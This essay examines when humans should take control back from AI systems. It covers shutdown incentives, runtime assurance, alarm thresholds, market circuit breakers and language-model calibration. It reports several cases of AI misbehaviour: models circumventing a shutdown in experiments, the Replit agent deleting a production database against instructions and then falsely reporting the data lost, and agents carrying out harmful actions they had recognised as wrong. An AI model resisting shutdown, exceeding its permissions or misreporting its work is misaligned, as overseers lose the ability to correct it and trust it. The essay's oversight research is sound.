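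Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further gap. Their robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human to decide. If it could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, consult that other source and then decide for itself.

Other researchers have defended a robot that sometimes disobeys. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises work by Milli and colleagues, a robot that acts on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every instruction. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It is a feature if the robot's confidence is justified. But a robot with unjustified confidence would also ignore the command, and the person at the switch may have no way to tell the two apart.

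Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this worry gives too little weight to what the system would learn from a request to stop. A system that prefers to keep running may still prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. How far this helps depends on how sure the system already is that continuing is harmless. If the robot in the example starts out 0.999 sure and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, a request to stop lowers that probability only to 0.981, and the robot would still rather continue. Thorstad also imagines people signalling how serious their concern is. If they would make an urgent request in 95 per cent of harmful cases and only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, such a request would lower the same robot's probability to about 0.51, and it would stop.

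The experiments Thorstad reviews give his view some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. However, shutdown would only have stopped these models from finishing maths problems, so the results don't show what a system would do if it were confident that stopping was a serious mistake.

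### Requiring deference whatever the system believes

The principal can instead require the system to obey a stop instruction regardless of its own estimate. The simplest way would be to give it a bonus for obeying, but Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), explains why a fixed bonus fails. If each task is worth up to 10 and obeying is worth 100, finishing eleven remaining tasks can be worth 110, so the system ignores the instruction. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, leaving the system no basis for choosing a useful action over a useless one.

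The proposed solution is to rank obeying instructions above completing tasks, instead of adding the two goals up. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the value of the task only when they are equal in that respect. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh an instruction to stop. The ranking also applies to an instruction to keep running, so the robot has no reason to bring about its own shutdown.

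Strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer commands. Driving always carries some risk of killing a person, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. An instruction to shut down is much clearer. Benavoli and colleagues consider it manageable as long as the system has a fallback state or a qualified person ready to take over, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system.

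Requiring the system to defer lowers the average result when its confidence is justified. If its probability of 0.999 is correct and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the requirement reduces the average result from 9.94 to 9.49. If the true probability is 0.9, the requirement raises the result from 4 to 8.3. The principal therefore gains from the requirement if there is more than about a 10 per cent chance that the true probability is 0.9 rather than 0.999. The decision to require deference depends on the principal's doubt about the system, which can remain even when the system is highly confident.

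Other methods may reduce an agent's performance more. Thorstad examines a proposal to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to extend its time from two steps to five and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, while an indifferent agent does so only half the time. The indifferent agent's loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the extra time increases. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and doubts that the risk of resistance is well enough established to justify them.

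*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) concedes that an agent that accepts every correction may still do a lot of damage before anyone asks for one. If such an agent is overconfident, it will not refer the cases it gets wrong to the principal. The principal can require it to refer every case of a certain kind, such as payments above a fixed amount, but the rule for selecting those cases must not depend on the agent's confidence.

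## Placing the trigger outside the system

If a system wrongly assesses its own performance as good, that assessment gives it no reason to ask for help. The principal can instead tie the return of control to something the assessment doesn't affect, such as the kind of action the system proposes, a measurement from a separate instrument, or the judgement of a person who can stop the system.

### Limits on what a system may do alone

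In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. The instructions worked only if the agent followed them, but an account without permission to delete the database would have stopped it either way. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident and calls permissions and separate environments the first line of defence.

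Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to restrict, because nobody can later correct a mistake the system missed. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files, 10 of them by mistake, and reviewing each deletion costs $1. If staff can restore a file for $20, the mistakes cost $200, so spending $1,000 to review every deletion would cost more than it saves. If nobody can restore the files and each loss costs $500, the mistakes cost $5,000 and the review is clearly worthwhile. The principal can make this decision with a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, even if the agent can't identify its own mistakes.

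Spending limits should cover the total as well as each payment. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval only for payments above £1,000 can spend £45,000 in fifty payments of £900.

These limits delay many harmless actions and miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. A principal who wants to catch that kind of harm needs someone or something to watch the agent.

### What European law requires of human oversight

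Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a safe stop with a stop button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

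The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 now applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028.

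Article 14 doesn't specify when the overseer should press the button. It also presupposes that the system can stop safely. A program that ranks job applicants can, but an aircraft in flight can't, so something else has to take control of it.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers handle this problem with runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and intervening before it becomes unsafe. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler safety controller that has been proven safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

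In a driverless car, the design could work as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates where the car could end up if it followed that command.
3. If the safety controller could still avoid a collision from there, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the switching logic gives control to the safety controller.

The switch must happen while the safety controller can still recover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If switching takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres first. The safety controller must therefore take over at least 50 metres from an obstacle, regardless of the complex controller's confidence level. At 30 metres per second, this minimum distance rises to 105 metres.

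*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the complex controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. In the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the safety controller is the automatic recovery manoeuvre.

Because the switch depends on the physical state of the system, it works even if malware has infected the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the safety controller and the switching logic on a separate chip. By then, engineers had used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

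It can be hard to prove in advance that a safety controller is safe, especially if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

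Such proofs hold only if the monitor's assumptions are true. The 2022 study of driverless vehicles assumes that an opposing vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time. If that vehicle swerves, the calculated safe region may be wrong. Runtime assurance therefore protects better against a controller that fails in a familiar environment than against a shock that changes the environment.

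Designers can allow for more possibilities by making the safe region smaller, but then the safety controller takes over more often when nothing is wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design that reduces unnecessary takeovers by passing some information from the safety controller to the complex one. The paper's own design lets the two controllers cooperate in perceiving their surroundings. Such links need care, because having two controllers offers little protection if the same fault can cause errors in both.

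*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The thresholds would come from tests before deployment and the monitors from formal verification. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well the combination would work.

An agent that manages computer systems has no equivalent of a stopping distance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate between AI agents and the cloud infrastructure they want to change. The gate can reliably block any change that has not passed its checks. A change that passes may still not be what the principal wanted, and the probability that it is depends on how well designers have calibrated the checks.

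### Setting the threshold

Where no one can prove a region safe, the principal has to decide how strong a warning justifies a takeover. Let p be the probability of an emergency given the alarm, H the harm that a takeover would avert in an emergency, and C the cost of a takeover. The principal should take over when

p × H > C

This resembles the referral rule, but uses a separate instrument's warning in place of the system's confidence. H is only the harm the takeover would prevent. If people rescue the situation half the time, H is half the damage an emergency would cause.

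The probability p that an alarm is real is often much lower than people expect. Suppose emergencies occur in 1 case in 1,000, and an alarm goes off in 95 per cent of emergencies and 5 per cent of ordinary cases. In 100,000 cases, it will go off in 95 of the 100 emergencies and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary cases. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are real, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm averted in a real emergency is more than about 54 times the harm a takeover causes.

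| Alarm | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real | Harm averted needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 54 |
| Catches every emergency | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% | 51 |
| One-tenth as many false alarms | 95 | 500 | 16% | 6.3 |
| Two independent alarms, both required | 90 | 250 | 27% | 3.8 |

When emergencies are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few emergencies. Requiring two alarms to go off works well if they fail for different reasons, but two programs that read the same faulty sensor will usually give the same false alarm.

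The same alarm is also more likely to be real when emergencies are more common. If the rate of emergencies rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 16 per cent of alarms are real, and a takeover is worthwhile if the harm it would avert in a real emergency is at least about 6 times the harm it causes.

These figures show whether responding to every alarm is better on average than ignoring them all, but not where to set the alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading passes a threshold, and readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average reading is 0 in ordinary cases and 3.29 in emergencies. A threshold of 1.645, halfway between the averages, produces the original alarm in the table.

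A reading of exactly 1.645 is equally likely in an emergency and in an ordinary case, so the probability of an emergency is still 1 in 1,000. Taking over at that reading is worthwhile only if the harm the principal averts is at least 1,000 times the harm the takeover causes. The multiple of 54 is an average over weak alarms like this one and much stronger ones.

If taking over in a real emergency averts 100 times the harm that a takeover causes, the principal should raise the threshold until the weakest alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, which happens at a reading of about 2.35. The alarm then catches 83 emergencies out of 100 instead of 95, but false alarms fall from 4,995 to about 940. Counting both missed emergencies and takeovers, the total harm falls from 5,590 to about 2,760 times that of one takeover. With no alarm, it would be 10,000. Having fewer false alarms also lets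 responders give each alarm more attention.

### Why taking and returning control need different thresholds

After taking back control, the principal has to decide when to return it. Using the same threshold for both decisions can make control pass back and forth repeatedly.

Suppose human control costs 10 an hour more than machine control and prevents incidents that cost 100 each. If handovers were free, a person should have control whenever the expected rate of incidents is above 0.1 an hour. But suppose each handover costs 5 and the expected rate alternates hourly between 0.12 and 0.08. With a single threshold of 0.1, control changes hands every hour. Human control saves a net 2 in each riskier hour, but taking control and returning it costs 10.

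The principal could instead take over when the rate reaches 0.2 and return control when it falls to 0.05. At a rate of 0.2, human control saves 10 an hour, enough to make up for both handovers within an hour. At 0.05, human control loses 5 an hour. Between the two thresholds, whoever has control keeps it.

The gap between the thresholds should be wider when handovers cause greater losses and narrower when changes in risk last longer. If a rate of 0.12 usually lasted a full day, human control would save 48 over that day, and taking over would be worthwhile at rates well below 0.2.

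### When incidents come in clusters

The calculations so far take the risk as given, but one mistake by an AI agent can make the next more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit may mislead it further. Yan and colleagues study when a person should take control of such an agent, how much checking to do, and when to hand control back.

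They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent forms or reports a false belief about the project, from action incidents, in which it attempts something invalid. In one recorded session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location after an earlier search had found the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, even though the code it had inspected contained that step.

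To represent such sequences, they use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

current rate = baseline rate + what remains of the effect of each past incident

In the simulations, a project lasts 8 units of time, and the baseline rate for both kinds of incident together is 0.6 per unit. One incident raises the rate to about 1.1. The rate then falls to about 0.78 after half a unit and about 0.70 after a full unit. Without any checking, and given unlimited time, each incident would directly cause 0.5 further incidents on average.

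#### Does the past predict the next mistake?

Yan and colleagues used two sets of recorded agent runs to test whether knowing about past incidents improves predictions of later ones. For each set, they fitted one model that included past incidents and one that didn't, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to events in data not used for fitting. They measured the difference in nats, units of natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.1 means a probability about 10 per cent higher.

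The first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Yan and colleagues used 163 sessions from five software projects and held back 78 sessions containing 52 incidents. Including past incidents improved predictions of the timing and kind of incidents by 15.3 nats (90 per cent interval 6.1 to 25.2), equivalent to giving each incident about a third more probability. Timing alone accounted for 10.0 nats (3.0 to 17.6).

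The second, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs in which agents worked on tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its logs lack exact times, so the researchers predicted whether each decision would contain a failure, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Across 9,017 decisions with 270 failures, using past failures improved the predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with an interval of 1.9 to 7.0. This is equivalent to assigning about 15 per cent more probability to each failure that occurred.

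The AgentLogs result rests on little data. Only 23 of its 52 held-back incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, and only eight sessions had more than one incident. In an earlier analysis that held back 26 sessions, the gain was 5.8 nats, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. The researchers call the labels provisional and both analyses exploratory, because they had already examined the data while choosing their models.

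Clusters of mistakes also don't prove that one mistake causes another, because an agent will make more mistakes on harder tasks. A recent mistake is a warning in either case, but the cause matters a great deal when deciding whether to take over. If mistakes cause further mistakes, a brief intervention can stop them, but if the task is hard, the mistakes will resume when the person leaves.

#### The supervisor's decision

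The rest of the study is theoretical and assumes that intervention breaks the chain. Under human control, a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to put into checking it. Checking weakens the effect of past incidents but leaves the baseline rate unchanged. Under AI control, the agent works alone with minimal automatic checks.

The supervisor's objective rewards project quality and penalises instability. It also applies a fixed penalty of 3.25 per unit of time under human control and 1.5 under AI control, with further penalties for work and checking. Each handover adds a penalty of 0.2, and switching too eagerly incurs a separate penalty.

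The supervisor chooses how fast to switch, not the exact moment. With full information, the best rate is

(advantage of switching − 0.2) ÷ 0.3

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The advantage is how much better the rest of the project is expected to go under the other controller. The person should therefore begin to take over only if human control is better by more than 0.2, and begin to hand back only if AI control is better by more than 0.2. The cost of a handover creates the two thresholds.

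Even at the maximum rate, the average wait is a quarter of a time unit, or about 3 per cent of the project. That delay is acceptable for a supervisor deciding where to spend an afternoon, but Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may require an immediate override, which their model doesn't cover.

They then trained a program by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try decisions in a simulator and reinforcing those that score well. The program received data on the timing of past incidents but not on the true risk. The table shows its average score over 4,096 simulated projects from each starting point. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

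| Method of supervision | Project starts under AI control | Project starts under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The program achieved about 93 per cent of the possible improvement over permanent AI control and 75 per cent of the possible improvement over permanent human control. Without information about the timing of past incidents, it did worse than permanent human control.

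The best division of work was very sensitive to conditions. In projects that started under AI control, a person was in charge 46 per cent of the time. That share fell to 1 per cent when the effect of past incidents was halved, and rose to 74 per cent when the effect was increased by half. Cutting the fixed cost of human control by 25 per cent raised the share to 76 per cent, and increasing it by 25 per cent lowered the share to 14 per cent. The chance of a burst of at least three incidents within one time unit was 57 per cent at the higher cost and 37 per cent at the lower cost.

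Raising the cost of a handover reduced switching and favoured whoever had control at the start. When Yan and colleagues doubled this cost, the human share rose from 58 to 82 per cent in projects that started under human control, but fell from 46 to 43 per cent in the others. A principal who expects handovers to be difficult should therefore consider carefully who has control at the start.

These results are weaker evidence for the method than they appear in the table. Of the eight learning methods the researchers tried, this was the only one to beat permanent human control. Two of the others did worse when given the timing of past incidents. The margins of error also leave out the variation from retraining the program.

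The simulator can't show that checking breaks chains of mistakes, because its designers built that effect into it. It also lets the supervisor see every incident immediately. The Replit agent reported that nobody could recover its user's data, so a count of incidents based on such reports would miss some. Yan and colleagues expect that detection delays would let incidents accumulate before a takeover and might make continuous supervision more valuable.

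### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges have used an external trigger since 1988. Their circuit breakers stop trading in all shares when prices fall too far in a day, regardless of what traders think of the fall. The present version uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

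The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes several attempts to set these thresholds. The first circuit breakers followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index, lost 22.6 per cent in a day. They stopped trading after falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.5 per cent stopped trading. The index then reached the second threshold, down about 7 per cent, and the market closed for the day.

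Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, concluded that the thresholds were too low. The Dow had fallen by 4.5 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 per cent. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent, not enough to reach that threshold, and recovered within minutes. The exchanges then chose the current thresholds, which took effect in 2012.

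#### The halts of March 2020

The 7 per cent threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The index never reached 13 per cent.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

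The mechanism worked. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, had to stop trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Rarely used triggers also need testing. In a 2022 filing with the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange committed to take part in every industry-wide test and to help report on each halt.

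It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm, because price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. But the group's members were the exchanges, their industry regulator and large trading firms, and prices might have steadied anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased just after trading reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

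A large fall in prices isn't necessarily an emergency. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many halts were necessary when the market was going through a major fundamental shock. If share prices were falling because companies had become less valuable, a halt only delayed the right price. The circuit breaker responds to the size of the fall, whatever its cause. It rarely fires, though. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent during a trading day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, or about once in 900 trading days.

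#### Does trading accelerate as a halt approaches?

People may change their behaviour when they can see a trigger approaching. In Lohmann's model of central banking, this is an advantage, because the banker makes concessions to avoid an override. But traders who fear being unable to sell during a trading halt have a reason to sell before it, and their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

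*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the market falls of March 2020 appeared to accelerate towards the threshold.

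The exchanges dispute that circuit-breaker thresholds attract prices. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent and turned back before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.2 per cent but stopped short of the 13 per cent threshold. The Working Group took this as evidence that neither threshold attracts prices. The World Federation of Exchanges adds in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. The federation is the exchanges' trade body, so it has an interest in the result.

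The March 2020 halts can't settle the question. Three of them came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, so there was little time to observe trading as prices neared the trigger. Only on 18 March did prices fall gradually, for about two hours. Shortly before that halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to normal for most groups of shares, which counts against a rush to sell, but this is evidence from only one day. Even if prices had fallen faster just before a halt, that wouldn't prove the magnet effect, since panics can accelerate without a circuit breaker.

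Evidence from China is less favourable to circuit breakers. Circuit breakers halted the Chinese market on 4 and 7 January 2016, and *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise it and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies individual shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 per cent of a halt. But the sample was small, and individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so the result may not apply to the United States.

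The magnet effect is most plausible where a halt would last longest, because being unable to sell until the next day is worse than waiting 15 minutes. In 1997 the second threshold was near the first, and reaching it ended trading for the day. That prospect may have added to the selling after the first halt. The American market has never reached the present 20 per cent threshold, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

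Exchanges could also choose a trigger that gives traders less reason to rush to trade before a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that halting trade at a set level of volatility, instead of a set price, weakens this magnet effect. But a volatility trigger could also halt trading during a sharp recovery, when few people would want a halt.

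## Can anyone tell that circumstances are extreme?

A stock exchange can halt trading after a 7 per cent fall without anyone judging whether the fall is an emergency. But self-referral and discretionary overrides both depend on such a judgement. A system that refers difficult cases to someone else has to recognise them, and a person who overrules a system has to notice when a case differs from those it handles well. Experiments suggest that both machines and people can often rank cases by difficulty better than chance, but are much worse at telling when a case is difficult enough that someone else should decide it.

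### How two misjudgements combine

If an error is 50 times as bad as a review, a system should act alone only when it has at least a 98 per cent chance of being right. A system that underestimates the harm tenfold will treat an error as only 5 times as bad, and will act when it estimates its chance of being right at 80 per cent. If it also overstates its accuracy by 5 percentage points, its true chance of being right may be only 75 per cent when it acts. Acting is then 12.5 times as bad as a review, on average.

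The table shows the effect over many cases, assuming the system's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. Losses are measured in units of one review, so having people review everything would mean a loss of 1 per case.

| System's fault | Acts alone above a true accuracy of | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.98 |
| Overstates accuracy by 5 points | 93% | 1.11 |
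| Underestimates harm tenfold | 80% | 2.60 |
| Both | 75% | 3.63 |

Together, the two faults add 2.65 to the loss, compared with 0.13 and 1.62 separately. The extra cases that the overconfident system accepts are its least reliable ones, and each error in them does ten times as much harm as the system estimates.

Underconfidence is also a problem, because the system refers cases it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

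### What language models do by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on recorded human decisions in five domains. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom people would save in a driverless-car dilemma. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person.

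In most runs, the prompt indicated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example by stating that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers plotted how often each model referred cases at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy at which the model referred half the cases as its implicit threshold.

These thresholds ranged from about 53 per cent to over 100 per cent. A threshold above 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would refer most cases even if its predictions were always right. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53 per cent and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91 per cent. These would be the right thresholds if an error were about 2 and 11 times as bad as a review, respectively. The prompts didn't specify how bad either was, so neither threshold was wrong in itself. But a principal who replaced one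 model with the other without changing the instructions would get a very different division of work.

To estimate what the models believed about their own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal and again measured how often each model referred cases. If a model referred 30 per cent, they looked up the accuracy at which it had referred 30 per cent before. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent against an actual 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. The method infers belief from behaviour, so a model that referred cases for some other reason would look unsure of its accuracy.

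The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as a referral, which means a model should refer a case when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. They also let the models reason at greater length.

| Share of correct decisions to act or refer | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
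| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out its comparison of the penalties for errors and referrals worked better, even on film preferences, which the training had left out. When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the model's score fell from almost 100 to about 84 per cent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. That did little harm when the penalty for an error was very low or very high, but when it was four times the penalty for a referral, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

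The principal could supply the missing figure from past results, though in an unprecedented situation there would be none.

### Do models respond to the stakes?

Evidence is mixed on whether models become more cautious when the penalty for errors is higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models answered almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that declining was the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "penalty-blind" when the penalty is in the prompt. Training with penalties produced models that took different levels of risk, but a separate model for each penalty worked better than one model that had to adjust to different penalties.

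Models adjusted somewhat in other experiments. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one in which leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't always make the choices with the highest expected reward. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected results. The paper also cites evidence that an instruction to abstain can matter more than the size of the penalty.

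*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) instead attributes the fault to models overestimating their chances of success. Given those estimates, the models in its experiments chose roughly rationally. Better estimates would fix these models, but would do little for a model that ignores the penalty.

Agents that act through software tools have to notice the stakes themselves, because no prompt states the penalty. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version of the task was sound and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as two contradictory records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 52.5 per cent.

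The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. On average, they correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of the unsound tasks that involved an action such as deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had returned the relevant information. *SEAM* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents carried out 18 to 51 per cent of a set of harmful actions, and in 81 to 89 per cent of those cases they had said, when asked separately, that the task should stop. An agent can therefore pass a test of recognising danger and still carry out a harmful action.

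### Confidence during long tasks

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone learns whether it has succeeded, whereas a prediction about a hotel booking takes one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, three times during it, and after it ended. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

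Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap at the end, with an average estimate of 77 per cent when it had succeeded in 22 per cent of tasks.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Falling confidence is a poor trigger for taking back authority. In estimates made during the work, GPT's confidence fell in 71 per cent of tasks and Claude's in 97 per cent, but by almost the same amount whether the task went on to succeed or fail. A principal who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted nearly all of Claude's tasks.

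Asking the second agent to search for bugs instead of check whether the work was correct reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT, this only lowered all estimates by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction based on the results did better. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on tasks that had failed, so the search may have revealed real problems, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

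Other studies of long tasks also found overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* reports that agents' average confidence halfway through such tasks was 77 per cent, while their success rate was 31 per cent. Their estimates became much more informative only near the end. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline using only the number of steps taken.

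Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent can judge its chance of success at each step accurately and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 95 per cent chance of success. The task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time if errors are independent, 95 per cent if they always occur together, and 50 per cent if no two ever occur together.

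Training can improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded agents for confidence that matched the outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agents learned to identify the tasks they would fail, but found it harder to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such training would therefore help a principal who assigns work in advance more than one who hopes for a warning when a familiar task goes wrong.

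### Are newer models better?

Researchers have tested several newer models in different ways. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. It predicted that it would solve 61.7 per cent of the 87 that proved suitable, but it solved 10.3 per cent. Part of this gap comes from selection, because a list of problems chosen for the model's high estimates will include many for which the estimate was too high.

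Even so, the model's estimates helped rank the problems. When a problem it solved was compared with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' confidence can rank cases but needs correction before anyone treats it as a probability.

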